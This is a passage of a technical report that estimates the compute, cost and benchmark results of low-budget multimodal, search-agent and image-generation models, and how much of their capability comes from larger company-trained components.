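In experiments at Microsoft, the effect of using fewer image tokens depended on the task. Aneja and colleagues trained a 5-billion-parameter test model with a limit of either 2,048 or 3,600 tokens per image. The higher limit, roughly enough for a 720p screen, nearly doubled the score on ScreenSpot-Pro, from 9.2 to 17.5. That benchmark tests whether a model can find small items on crowded, high-resolution screens. On MathVista, which has simpler figures, the limit made almost no difference (45.2 and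 44.9). Cutting image tokens therefore makes sense for a model that describes photographs, but not for one that operates a computer.

### Training some parts and splitting the rest

Training takes six operations per parameter per token: two to compute the model's output and four to work backwards and determine how each parameter should change. A frozen encoder needs only the first two, because it comes first in the model and nothing before it has to learn. Training the encoder during Open-Qwen2VL's pre-training would have added about 1.2 trillion operations per image-text pair, an increase of 54%. If the backbone had processed all 729 image tokens, the increase would have been only 16%, because the backbone would have accounted for much more of the total computation.

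A stage that freezes the backbone and trains only the projector still needs about four of the six operations, because the correction signal has to pass back through the backbone to reach the projector. Freezing does save a lot of memory, because the GPUs no longer have to store gradients and running averages for the backbone's billions of parameters.

Wang and colleagues tested how freezing the encoder affects quality, though only during instruction tuning on their smaller set of 665,000 examples. Training the encoder instead raised the average score from 56.0 to 56.3. The score on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the image, rose by 2.2 points, while the MMMU score fell by 1.9. On this evidence, freezing the encoder was the right choice for a group with eight GPUs.

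Freezing the encoder probably hurts performance more when there is more training data. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 trained only the projector on the first 558,000 examples and the whole model after that. The paper then compares the encoder from a trained 3-billion-parameter version with the original encoder, using the same backbone and training data for both. The trained encoder averaged 64.8 on tests of reading text and documents, compared with 61.1 for the original, and scored nearly 13 points higher on OCRBench. A frozen encoder can't improve in this way.

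Even with the encoder frozen, a small model can use much of a GPU's memory. In a common set-up, each trainable parameter needs about 16 bytes, so Open-Qwen2VL's backbone takes up 24 of the 40 gigabytes on each of the group's A100s before any data is loaded. Sharding divides this load among the GPUs, so each of eight GPUs stores about 3 gigabytes and fetches the other pieces when it needs them. This doesn't change what the model learns, but the GPUs spend time exchanging data.

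The choice of software affects training time. Wang and colleagues compared two programs that split a model across GPUs in the same way, PyTorch's FSDP and Microsoft's DeepSpeed ZeRO-3, and found FSDP about 17% faster per training step. For a pre-training run of 220 GPU-hours, that saves roughly 40 GPU-hours without reducing quality.

### Cheaper reinforcement learning

Low-budget projects have often skipped reinforcement learning, partly because the model must generate many answers before it can learn from any of them. The problem is worse for search agents, which look things up on the web before they answer. An agent may have to identify a building from a photograph, find a page about it and read the year it opened, and the GPUs can sit idle while pages load.

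In *SimpleSearch-VL*, Dai, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained such an agent on a single machine with eight H200 GPUs. The team, from two Chinese universities and the company Ant Group, started with Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B. Instruction tuning on 5,000 recorded searches took 2 hours, and reinforcement learning on 2,000 examples took 16 hours.

The method has the model attempt each question several times, and compares every attempt with the others:

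advantage of an attempt = its reward − the average reward of the other attempts

A correct answer earns 1 point and correct formatting earns 0.5. Each attempt's advantage is its score minus the average score of the other attempts. If four attempts are all well formatted but only one is correct, the correct one has an advantage of 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 and each of the others has −0.33. Training then makes the correct attempt more likely and the others less likely. But if all four are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

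Dai and colleagues reduced this waste by changing how many attempts each question gets. Their system starts with more questions than it needs and makes four attempts at each. If all four fail, it makes up to four more, stopping at the first success. The training step can go ahead once enough questions have both right and wrong answers, without waiting for the slowest web pages. In a test, this took about as long as the standard method and raised the average score by 6.2 points. The extra attempts produced a correct answer in 17.7% of the cases where the first four had failed.

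They also included thumbnails in the reverse image search results so that the model can compare them with the original picture, since a search may return a page about a similar but different object. Removing the thumbnails lowered the trained model's average score by 3.7 points. The model also summarises web pages itself, which was faster than running a separate summarising model and gave scores about two points higher. Most of these tests used only 100 questions per benchmark, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

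Dai and colleagues compare their agent, SimpleSearch-VL, with *OpenSearch-VL* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which starts from the same Qwen3-VL-8B model. SimpleSearch-VL averages 70.3 on four shared benchmarks, while OpenSearch-VL averages 58.3. OpenSearch-VL used 36,000 recorded searches and 8,000 reinforcement learning examples. Its reinforcement learning took ten days on 64 Nvidia H20s. The instruction tuning before that took another two days on 256 H20s, so comparing only the reinforcement learning stages would understate the computing it used.

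Most of that lead existed before either team trained anything. When each team tested the original Qwen3-VL-8B with its own search tools, the scores were already far apart.

| | Untrained model with the team's tools | After training | Gain | GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSearch-VL | 54.6 | 70.3 | 15.7 | 144 H200-hours |
| OpenSearch-VL | 43.7 | 58.3 | 14.6 | about 27,600 H20-hours |

Better tools and prompts account for about 11 of the 12 points. The training itself improved the two agents by similar amounts, so the notable result is that Dai and colleagues used far less compute.

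SimpleSearch-VL used 192 times fewer GPU-hours than OpenSearch-VL, but it trained on H200s, while OpenSearch-VL trained on H20s, a much weaker chip that Nvidia designed to meet American export rules. By Nvidia's specifications, an H200 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on the 16-bit numbers common in training, and an H20 about 148 trillion, so the H200 is 6.7 times as fast at arithmetic. When a model generates text, though, speed often depends on how fast the chip can read the parameters from memory, and the H200 is only 1.2 times as fast at that. Reinforcement learning involves both kinds of work, so OpenSearch-VL's training was equivalent to somewhere between 4,100 and 23,000 H200-hours, or about 30 to 160 times what SimpleSearch-VL used.

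Neither figure includes the larger models that both teams relied on. A 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL produced the recorded searches for SimpleSearch-VL, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro checked and rewrote the reasoning in them. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the recorded searches for OpenSearch-VL.

### Does a data mixture tuned on small runs stay best on large ones?

A developer also has to decide how much of each kind of data to use. Testing mixtures on the full model takes a lot of compute, so developers often test them on small models and use the best one for the final run. This saves compute only if the mixtures rank the same way at the larger size.

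The broadest study of the question for multimodal models is from October 2026. Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, a different group from the one behind the Brown survey, trained 268 models with 457 million to 8.3 billion parameters on text, images and audio. They fitted a formula for the error on each kind of data:

error = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

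Here E is the error that no amount of training removes. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens of that kind, both adjusted for the effects of the other data in the mixture. Repeated tokens count for less in D. The exponents α and β determine how quickly the error falls as the model and the data grow.

The best mixture of text and images should change with scale, because β is 0.34 for text and 0.51 for images, so the benefit of extra images runs out sooner. If we consider only the data term and weight both errors equally, the best number of image tokens grows as the number of text tokens to the power 1.34/1.51, or about 0.89. If 20% images is best for a small run, the best share falls to about 16% with ten times as much text and about 10% with a thousand times as much. By this estimate, a mixture tuned on a small run would be slightly off for a run ten times as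 large and badly off for one a thousand times as large.

These numbers do not transfer directly to models like Open-Qwen2VL. Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues warn that their coefficients depend on the design of the model and the data, and their models learn to generate images as well as understand them. Text interfered with learning about images overall, but it helped image understanding when the group analysed that separately. The formula predicted the error within 2.6% in eight of nine checks on new runs, including one with a 12.6-billion-parameter model. It missed when they continued training a text-only model on data that was only one-fifth text, and the model's error on text jumped and did not settle. Low-budget projects also start from text-only backbones, so this result is a reason to keep plenty of text in the mixture.

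The study also found that a second pass over the same images was worth 63% as much as new images, and a third pass only 23%.

Direct tests suggest that a data mixture tuned at small scale usually remains a good one with a larger model or more data. In *DecoupleMix*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched for a mixture at ByteDance, using a 4-billion-parameter model and 2.5 billion tokens per run. Compared with the common practice of pooling all the filtered data, their mixture raised the average score over 16 benchmarks by 1.6 points at that scale, by 1.4 with four times as much data and by 1.2 in a 32-billion-parameter model. *MergeMix* (2026) reports that a mixture found with an 8-billion-parameter model beat a hand-tuned one in a 16-billion-parameter model.

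Wen and colleagues made a bigger jump, from models with 0.5 billion parameters to ones with 7 billion. Their mixture of training tasks beat the best alternative by 4.0 points with the Qwen2 backbone but by only 1.7 with the stronger Qwen2.5. Even those gains are uncertain, because a baseline that sampled tasks and image types evenly scored 46.7 in one set of experiments and 37.2 in another, a difference larger than either gain. Wen and colleagues also report that their mixtures reach a given training error in about half as many steps, but some data are easier to predict than others, so models with the same error on different mixtures may not be equally capable.

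None of these tests repeated the search at the larger size, so they show only that the mixture beat a particular alternative, not that it was the best available. Work on text models gives reasons to doubt that it was. Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, trained small, medium and large models on the same mixture. Relative to the small model, the large model reduced error 2.4 times as much as the medium model did on mathematics, and 4.3 times as much on factual knowledge. A larger model therefore benefits from the two kinds of data in different proportions. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) reports that very small test runs are also unreliable for hard skills such as mathematics and coding, because the models do not train long enough to learn them.

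For a university group, the drift is probably tolerable, since its final model is seldom more than ten or twenty times the size of its test models. The computing needed for the search is a bigger obstacle. Wen and colleagues trained 50 small models to find their mixture of tasks. If each had used as much data as the final model, the search would have taken more than three times as much computing as the final run, so test models also have to be trained on far less data. The 268 models in the October study took about 300,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's GH200, which would keep eight of those chips running for more than four years.

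Small groups can avoid much of this by copying a published recipe. When Xie and colleagues tested only the balance between broad categories, such as captions and documents, the mix from their own search scored 57.1, and the proportions from LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 scored 57.0.

### Techniques that large developers use too

Large companies use most of these methods and invented several of them. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 merges each group of four neighbouring image patches into one token, as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL does. Its developers trained it with software from Baidu. The mixture searches came from ByteDance and, for *MixAtlas*, partly from Apple. Tencent and Ant Group took part in the two search-agent projects.

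Companies get similar savings. ByteDance trained its 4-billion-parameter model on 80 billion multimodal tokens, far fewer than Alibaba used for Qwen3-VL-4B, and both models averaged 62.5 in Xie and colleagues' tests. Aneja and colleagues at Microsoft spent five to ten minutes inspecting each public dataset by hand to decide which to drop and which to correct. A university group could do the same.

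Companies make less use of the methods that sacrifice quality. Microsoft trained only the projector for less than 1% of its training tokens, found that extending this stage did not help, and then trained the whole model at high resolution. A group with eight GPUs may have to keep the encoder frozen and the images small for much longer. Techniques that save compute without sacrificing quality, such as packing and better data selection, lower the cost of training for everyone. Companies can adopt whatever universities publish, but Xie and colleagues point out that the leading companies keep their own data recipes secret.

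## How much of the capability is inherited from larger training runs?

LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 cost $16,000 and Open-Qwen2VL about $1,700, but both groups started with a ready-made vision encoder and a language backbone that Alibaba had spent far more to train. For LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, another model also wrote the captions. Each group contributed well under 1% of the total compute. The dependence on larger training runs is somewhat weaker than that share suggests, because a few recent projects have rebuilt the borrowed parts with much less compute than the originals took.

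### Adding up the stages

Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, define a model's lifetime compute as the total compute of the training stages behind it. (This team works at Meta and New York University. The hardware survey described earlier came from Brown University.) For a typical multimodal model:

lifetime compute = encoder pretraining + text-only training + multimodal training

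Brown and colleagues leave out instruction tuning, which followed the same recipe for every model they compared. Low-budget projects can't ignore it as easily, because instruction tuning probably took about three-quarters of Open-Qwen2VL's GPU time.

A project's lifetime compute is the sum of added compute, which the project uses itself, and inherited compute, which others used to make the components it starts from. Developers rarely report either in full, so the figures below are estimates.

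For the 8-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, most of the added compute went into mid-training, which took 11,366 GPU-hours. At 40% utilisation:

11,366 × 3,600 × 312 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 5.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

Estimating the training compute from the size of the dataset gives a similar result. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* reports packed sequences of about 8,000 tokens. At that length, the data come to at least 63 billion tokens, and training the backbone on them took at least 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

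The backbone was Qwen3-8B, which has 8.2 billion parameters. The Gamayun Team (2025), in *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery*, puts Qwen3's training data at 36 trillion tokens, so Alibaba's share was roughly:

6 × 8.2 × 10⁹ × 36 × 10¹² ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The added part is therefore about 0.3% of the total, or 0.4% with the estimated 2,900 GPU-hours of instruction tuning. The $16,000 budget implies a price of $1.41 per GPU-hour. At that price, the inherited part would cost about $5.5 million, and running it on one machine with eight A100s would take 56 years.

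The vision encoder adds little to the inherited compute. It has about 300 million parameters, and its developers trained it on 450 million images. One pass over those images takes roughly 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so even thirty passes would add less than 1%.

Open-Qwen2VL has a smaller backbone, so its encoder accounts for a larger share of the inherited compute. Alibaba trained the backbone, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 18 trillion tokens. Brown and colleagues calculate that SigLIP 2, the successor to Open-Qwen2VL's encoder, trained on 10 trillion image tokens. For an encoder with 400 million parameters, that comes to about 2.4 × 10²² FLOP. If the original SigLIP needed a similar amount, Google used around 80 times as much compute to train the encoder as the university group used in total.

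| | LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | Open-Qwen2VL |
|---|---|---|
| Added compute | 5.1 × 10²¹ FLOP (mid-training only) | about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| Inherited with the backbone | 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Added share | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Time to train the backbone on eight A100s | 56 years | 5 years |

These shares measure compute, not capability. Qwen3-8B takes only text, so without the last 0.3% of compute the model could not use images. But when the model answers a university-level chemistry question about a diagram, most of the chemistry knowledge comes from the backbone. The team's test with a shared backbone showed that a newer backbone also accounted for much of the 4-billion-parameter version's lead over Alibaba's smaller model.

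### Captions and answers from larger models

A small project can also inherit capability through its data. In distillation, a model is trained on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. This practice is now so common that even careful "from scratch" experiments rely on it. Brown and colleagues trained every part of their models themselves, but used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-32B to generate the captions.

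Compute budgets seldom include the compute used to generate such captions. Suppose a captioner with 32 billion parameters reads 1,000 image tokens and writes 200 words' worth of tokens for each image. At two operations per parameter per token, captioning 85 million images would take about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, more than LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 used for mid-training. The model's developers don't name their captioner, so the real figure could be several times higher or lower.

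It is less clear how much these captions improve the finished model. In *OpenVision*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained vision encoders at the University of California, Santa Cruz, on a billion-image collection that a Llama-3-based model had recaptioned. Encoders trained without the synthetic captions did worse across multimodal benchmarks. Brown and colleagues, however, found that pretraining an encoder on rewritten captions instead of the original web text made little difference. The two results may be compatible, because all of Brown and colleagues' models later trained on the rewritten captions in the multimodal stage, which could have hidden any earlier benefit.

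The evidence on what imitation fails to transfer is better, though it comes from text models. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on answers from ChatGPT. Human raters liked the results, but on tasks that the copied answers did not cover well, the models closed little or none of the gap to ChatGPT, because they had learned its style more than its factual accuracy. Starting from a stronger base model helped more than adding imitation data.

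The Gamayun Team used imitation in a way that fits this finding, relying on a larger model for the test format and on pretraining for the knowledge. Their 1.5-billion-parameter language model was weak at multiple-choice tests, apparently because small models struggle with the format even when they have learned the answer. The team used Google's Gemma 3 12B to write about 380,000 practice questions. They based these only on documents their model had already seen in pretraining, because earlier research suggested that teaching new facts this late in training makes a model more likely to invent things.

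Imitation works better on a narrow task that the copied data cover thoroughly, such as web search, for which the agents described earlier were trained on larger models' recorded searches. The main alternative to imitation is to pay annotators, as Molmo2's developers did.

Copied data can also carry over mistakes. In *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe automatic checks that catch looping or empty captions, but warn that factual errors can still get through.

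### Which parts need separate pretraining?

The pretrained encoder would be the easiest part to give up for a group that wanted to inherit less. Brown and colleagues compared models trained with and without pretrained encoders, using the same data, backbone design and lifetime compute. Their compute budgets ranged from 6.5 × 10²⁰ to 2.9 × 10²² FLOP. After instruction tuning, they tested each model on 16 sets of visual questions and 12 language benchmarks.

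An encoder trained from random values together with a 1.7-billion-parameter backbone did as well as a pretrained encoder on a budget of 1.04 × 10²² FLOP. This held for four pretraining methods when pretraining the encoder took 7.4% or 15% of the budget. When it took 60%, the resulting model was clearly worse because too little compute remained for multimodal training.

A small group can get a pretrained encoder for free, so Brown and colleagues also ran a comparison that did not count the compute used in pretraining. Longer pretraining raised the encoder's accuracy at recognising objects from 80.4% to 84.4% but did not improve the finished model's answers to visual questions. A model whose encoder was trained from scratch in the multimodal stage answered them equally well.

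Removing the encoder altogether gave different results. An encoder-free model feeds image patches almost directly into the backbone, which has to learn to process images using the same parameters it uses for text. The table compares designs with a 1.7-billion-parameter backbone and 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP.

| Design | Visual questions, average | Reading text and charts | Language, average |
|---|---|---|---|
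| Encoder trained from scratch | 44.4 | 38.2 | 49.7 |
| No encoder | 39.0 | 25.2 | 50.7 |
| No encoder, backbone enlarged by 0.4 billion parameters | 38.8 | 25.1 | 51.4 |
| No encoder, 0.4 billion vision-only parameters in the first eight layers | 45.0 | 36.0 | 50.4 |

Enlarging the backbone by the encoder's parameter count did not help with images, but reserving the added parameters for image tokens in the early layers did. When Brown and colleagues put these parameters in the last eight layers instead, the average score on visual questions fell to 35.1. For backbones from 0.6 to 6.4 billion parameters, an encoder-free model needed about three times as much compute to match one with an encoder.

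The model therefore needs some parameters of its own for vision, but they don't have to be pretrained. This also held when Brown and colleagues started from a language model they had already trained on a trillion tokens. In that case, the new encoder even did better than a free pretrained one, mostly on charts and text in images.

A group with eight GPUs may still have good reason to use SigLIP. The multimodal stage in that last experiment used roughly 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, about sixty times as much as Open-Qwen2VL's training on captions, and a new encoder may not learn enough in the shorter run. Brown and colleagues also pretrained their encoders on the same images they used later, so they can't rule out that a released encoder helps because it has seen other images.

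A project can skip the separate encoder stage, but it still needs extensive language training, either its own or inherited from an existing model. Text-only sequences made up 70% of the multimodal training mixture, yet the resulting models still did poorly on general knowledge. In the experiment in the table, the model with an encoder scored 36.7 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B scores about 62, though a different group ran that test.

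Inheriting a text-only backbone can make a model worse at visual tasks. With the number of image-text examples held fixed, models trained on text alone for the first 25% to 75% of the run did clearly worse on visual questions than models trained on both text and images throughout. A group that could afford to train on text and images together from the start would probably get better performance from each FLOP.

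Few academic labs have enough computing power to train a model of useful size from scratch. The smallest computing budget in the study would take about a week on eight A100s, and the largest would take 336 days. That is enough to train a 4-billion-parameter model on the equivalent of 1.1 trillion tokens, about 3% of Qwen3's training data.

### Rebuilding the borrowed parts

Universities have nevertheless trained each of the main components. Li and colleagues released more than 25 encoders, the largest with 632 million parameters. They reduced the computation by starting with small images. Their 300-million-parameter encoder first processed 12.8 billion image-text pairs at 84 by 84 pixels, or only 36 patches per image, and then far fewer pairs at higher resolutions. By the usual rule, the image side of this training took about 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 18 days on eight A100s. The text networks that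 helped train the encoder would add to that.

Li and colleagues then attached this encoder to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 backbone and compared it with OpenAI's CLIP encoder of the same size. With both encoders frozen, theirs scored 61.2 on TextVQA to CLIP's 59.1, and 70.5 on the general test SEED to CLIP's 67.5. When they trained the encoders along with the rest of the model, most of the lead disappeared, and CLIP moved ahead on TextVQA by 69.4 to 68.3. CLIP dates from 2021, so matching it in 2025 was not a frontier result, but their largest comparison, with Google's newer SigLIP, was also roughly even.

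Language backbones were out of reach for longer. In August 2026 a group at Tsinghua University released Puro-2B, a text-only model with about 2 billion parameters. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes how the group trained it from random values on RTX 5090 gaming cards. They used 24 cards for ten days and 96 for another week, and an investment firm donated some of the computing. The best version was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took 22,514 GPU-hours and about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP.

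The paper's title claims that its model matches Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B "within $5090", which is true of a version that cost $4,400. That version averages 55.5 across 15 language benchmarks, and Qwen2-1.5B averages 55.1. The best version cost $6,900 and scores 57.8, compared with 60.7 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 65.3 for the newer Qwen3-1.7B. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that some test questions may have leaked into the later training data, which could account for part of the best version's gain.

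Much of the saving comes from the price of the hardware. Luo and colleagues count $0.31 per GPU-hour, based on electricity and five years of ownership rather than a rental price, because Nvidia's licence terms keep these cards off most public rental services. The same computation would cost about $67,000 on A100s rented at $1.79 an hour and running at 40% utilisation. The $6,900 figure excludes failed runs, data preparation and the experiments used to choose the data. Those experiments started from Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, and the training data include text written by other models, so even Puro-2B inherits some of its capability from other models.

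Still, Puro-2B came within three points of Qwen2.5-1.5B using a tenth of the compute. The Gamayun Team reports a similar result with a model trained on 2.5 trillion tokens, which beat Qwen2.5-1.5B on most tasks and was comparable to Qwen3 outside mathematics and MMLU. The amount of compute used to train an inherited model is therefore a poor guide to the cost of replacing that model. If Open-Qwen2VL's recipe were applied to Puro-2B, the final runs would cost under $9,000 in total, though the backbone would be slightly weaker and the encoder would still be borrowed.

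The same approach becomes expensive as models grow. If a tenth of Alibaba's compute were also enough to train a fair substitute for Qwen3-8B, the run would take 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, or more than five years on eight A100s. At Puro-2B's price per operation, it would cost around $73,000. The actual cost would probably be higher, because each gaming card has only 32 gigabytes of memory and the cards exchange data slowly.

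### Apertus, a public model family

The most complete attempt to do without a company's backbone is Apertus, a fully open family of models from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre. They trained the first version from scratch on 15 trillion tokens of text and released it in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Apertus 1.5, released in October 2026, continued the training with text, images and audio, adding about 4 trillion tokens for the smaller model and 2 trillion for the larger one.

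By the usual rule for estimating training compute, the 8-billion-parameter model took about 9 × 10²³ FLOP in total, half as much as Qwen3-8B alone. The 70-billion-parameter model took about 7 × 10²⁴. One machine with eight A100s would need 29 years to train the smaller model and well over 200 to train the larger one. More than a hundred people worked on the project, which ran on Alps, the Swiss national supercomputer. The project shows what public institutions can do together, which is very different from what one research group can do.

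Apertus still relies partly on other models. Instead of a conventional vision encoder, it uses a tokenizer from the open model Emu3.5, which replaces each block of 16 by 16 pixels with one of 131,072 codes. The backbone processes these codes like words in a new language. Open-weight models from other developers also rewrote some of the captions.

Xu and colleagues tested Apertus against other open models. Thinking mode, in the second column, lets the model reason at length before it answers.

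| Benchmark | Apertus 1.5 8B | 8B with thinking | Apertus 1.5 70B | Molmo2-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU (exam questions) | 39.8 | 52.2 | 44.2 | 52.6 | 53.9 |
| MathVista (mathematics) | 61.0 | 66.7 | 61.4 | 63.9 | 79.6 |
| DocVQA (documents) | 84.8 | 86.2 | 82.6 | 69.1 | 95.7 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 78.7 | 66.0 | 72.8 | 73.1 | 85.2 |
| GQA (everyday scenes) | 59.2 | 52.8 | 58.4 | 56.6 | 61.6 |

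With thinking mode off, Apertus trails Molmo2-8B, which builds on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, by 13 points on MMMU, the test that depends most on knowledge. Thinking mode closes almost all of that gap but makes Apertus worse on charts. Qwen3-VL-8B beats the standard Apertus models on all five tests. The larger Apertus model does little better than the smaller one, perhaps because it trained on far fewer images.

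Comparing Apertus with LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 shows how valuable good components can be. The second round of training for Apertus 8B took nearly 40 times as much compute as LLaVA-OneVision-1.5's mid-training. But LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 started with Alibaba's backbone and a strong pretrained encoder, and it scored 95.0 on DocVQA and 86.5 on ChartQA in its developers' tests. The comparison is a little unfair to Apertus, because its training also had to improve its text abilities and teach it to understand speech. Xu and colleagues suspect that Apertus reads text in images poorly mainly because its image codes are coarse, so a better tokenizer might help more than extra compute.

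### Adaptation or creation?

One response to the 0.3% figure is that it doesn't matter, because researchers routinely reuse public software, datasets and instruments without adding their development costs to the cost of each experiment. Downloading Qwen3-8B doesn't use it up. A hospital deciding whether to adapt a model to read its own scans needs to know the cost of adapting it, regardless of how much compute Alibaba has already spent.

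The comparisons with company models are also fairer than they look from the figure. Alibaba built its vision models on its own language models, so both sides started with the benefit of similar earlier training. Open-Qwen2VL nearly matched Qwen2-VL with about 1% of the multimodal tokens, so the gain in efficiency is real, though it applies only to the last stages of training.

The other response is that these projects measure the cost of adapting capability, not of creating it. A cheap run can connect images to what a language model already knows, and it can teach specific skills such as pointing or reading charts. There is little evidence that it can supply broad knowledge or reasoning that the backbone lacks. This view is more relevant to who controls AI capability, because whoever trains the backbone decides its size, what it learns and whether anyone else may download it.

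Academic groups depend more heavily on company backbones as models get larger. A well-supported university group can now train its own 2-billion-parameter backbone, so starting from Alibaba's at that size is mostly a convenience. To train one with 8 billion parameters, a group would need a large grant or several years on its own machine. At 70 billion, the only model in this report built without a company's backbone required a national supercomputer to train, and it still performs worse on images than an 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba.

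## Does the same hold for models that generate images and video?

Image generators depend much less on company backbones. Their largest network doesn't need the broad knowledge of a language model, so a small group can train it from scratch, and several have done so for under $2,000. But the cheapest video models that compete with commercial ones cost about $200,000 to train, and some of those also start from a company's model.

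### How a diffusion model uses compute

Most open image generators are diffusion models. During training, software adds random noise to a picture, and the network learns to recover the picture from the noisy version and a caption. To generate a picture, the model starts with pure noise and removes it gradually over perhaps 30 steps, guided by the user's prompt.

The system usually has three parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors. A denoiser uses those vectors to generate a small grid of numbers that represents an image. An image compressor (a variational autoencoder) shrinks pictures into such grids for training and expands the generated grids into pixels. Low-budget projects typically use a pretrained text encoder and compressor, keep both frozen, and train the denoiser from scratch.

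The denoiser cuts each grid into patches, and its training compute is roughly proportional to:

images processed × parameters × patches per image

Attention compares every patch with every other, so the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of patches. This computation is minor for small images but substantial for video.

### An image model for $1,890

In *Stretching Each Dollar* (2024), Sehwag, Kong and colleagues at Sony AI and the University of California, Riverside, discarded 75% of the patches during most of the training. Earlier projects had also discarded patches, but the denoiser then received no information about most of the picture, and quality fell sharply. Before discarding any, Sehwag and colleagues passed all the patches through a light mixing network, a few transformer layers that spread information between them, so the remaining patches still carried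 information about the whole picture. Each phase ended with a short period of training on all the patches.

They tested this on a small dataset using FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures (lower is better). Their method scored 7.09, while using patches four times as large, which reduces the number of patches by the same amount, scored 9.38. In a separate comparison, their method only slightly outperformed a smaller network trained with the same compute, 6.96 to 7.09.

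The final model has 1.16 billion parameters and took 2.6 days to train on eight H100s. By the paper's cost breakdown, running every step without masking would have cost about $4,600, so masking saved around 60%. The run used 3.45 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about as much as Open-Qwen2VL's developers used to build on their borrowed backbone. The $1,890 excludes the compute for running the text encoder and compressor over the training data, which Sehwag and colleagues treat as a one-time cost that later runs can share.

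The model scored an FID, where lower is better, of 12.7 on captions from COCO, a standard collection of photographs. Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 2022, scored 11.2 with 118 times as much compute, and PixArt-α scored 7.3 with 14 times as much. On GenEval, which checks whether a picture contains the requested objects in the right colours and numbers, the model scored 0.46, just above Stable Diffusion 1.5 at 0.43. It placed objects correctly relative to each other only 9% of the time and couldn't spell simple words. Reaching a two-year-old standard now took far less compute, but the best models were well ahead, with Stable Diffusion 3 scoring 0.68 on GenEval.

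Even this model relied on other models for more than its frozen parts, since 15 million of its 37 million training images came from other image generators. Better borrowed parts also don't always help a small project. When Sehwag and colleagues switched to a compressor that keeps more detail, like those larger models use, the GenEval score fell to 0.40. They suspect that the richer grids take more training to learn.

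### The low-budget image models of 2026

Training costs have since fallen further. In *Asuka-FM*, Rodrigo González, Olmos and colleagues (2026) trained a 206-million-parameter denoiser on a single RTX 4090 gaming card in about 160 hours, for under $55. With a denoiser this small, running the frozen compressor can take up most of each training step.

In *HobbyLM*, Santhanalakshmi Ganesan (2026) trained a 333-million-parameter model that generates 1,024-by-1,024-pixel images. The main run cost about $300, or $445 with all the experiments. The model's compressor shrinks images by a factor of 32 in each direction, which leaves 1,024 patches, compared with 4,096 in a common set-up that uses a factor of 8 and two-by-two patches.

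*PRX Part 3* (2026) describes how the photo-editing company Photoroom trained a model directly on pixels, without a compressor, for 24 hours on 32 H200s for about $1,500. Half the patches skipped most of the denoiser's layers. An extra training signal pulled the denoiser's internal vectors towards those of DINOv3, a pretrained vision encoder, so the project removed one inherited component but added another. The pictures had texture glitches and some odd anatomy, which Photoroom attributes to short training and limited data. Photoroom's *PRX Pixel* adds that this run only tested the recipe and that the company trained its released model separately.

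The strongest claim comes from a much larger project. *SeFi-Image* (SeFi Team, 2026) reports that its 5-billion-parameter model matches or beats Alibaba's Qwen-Image and Z-Image on standard benchmarks. The model works out a picture's layout slightly ahead of its texture, which speeds up learning. Training took 125,000 GPU-hours on A800s, compared with 314,000 on the faster H800s for Z-Image. At the Brown survey's cloud price, the run would still cost about $230,000. The team also used 450 million images from an internal collection, which few universities could assemble.

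Some models both interpret and generate images. *Argus-Unified* (2026) reports training one for about $2,000 on 15.6 million samples, starting from a pretrained vision-language model. This approach again depends on a company-scale backbone, whose knowledge may not carry over into the generated images. In *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (2026), models taught new facts through questions and answers improved at answering but barely at drawing the same facts. When the researchers trained the two abilities separately, answering accuracy levelled off near 80% after a few thousand steps, while drawing accuracy took far longer to approach that level.

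### Do people prefer the same models as the benchmarks?

Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* ranks models by Elo rating, the system used in chess, based on people's choices between pictures. Its September 2026 edition covers 165 models. It includes none of the low-budget models above, but it does include several that their developers used for comparison. The table shows these models' Elo ratings beside their GenEval scores. DeepSeek reported the GenEval score for its own model, Janus-Pro, and the others come from Sehwag and colleagues.

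| Model | GenEval | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.43 | 455 |
| Sehwag and colleagues' model | 0.46 | not ranked |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.50 | 548 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.55 | 677 |
| DALL-E 3 | 0.67 | 776 |
| Janus-Pro | 0.80 | 532 |
| Qwen-Image-2.1, the best open-weight model | – | 1035 |
| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst, the overall leader | – | 1195 |

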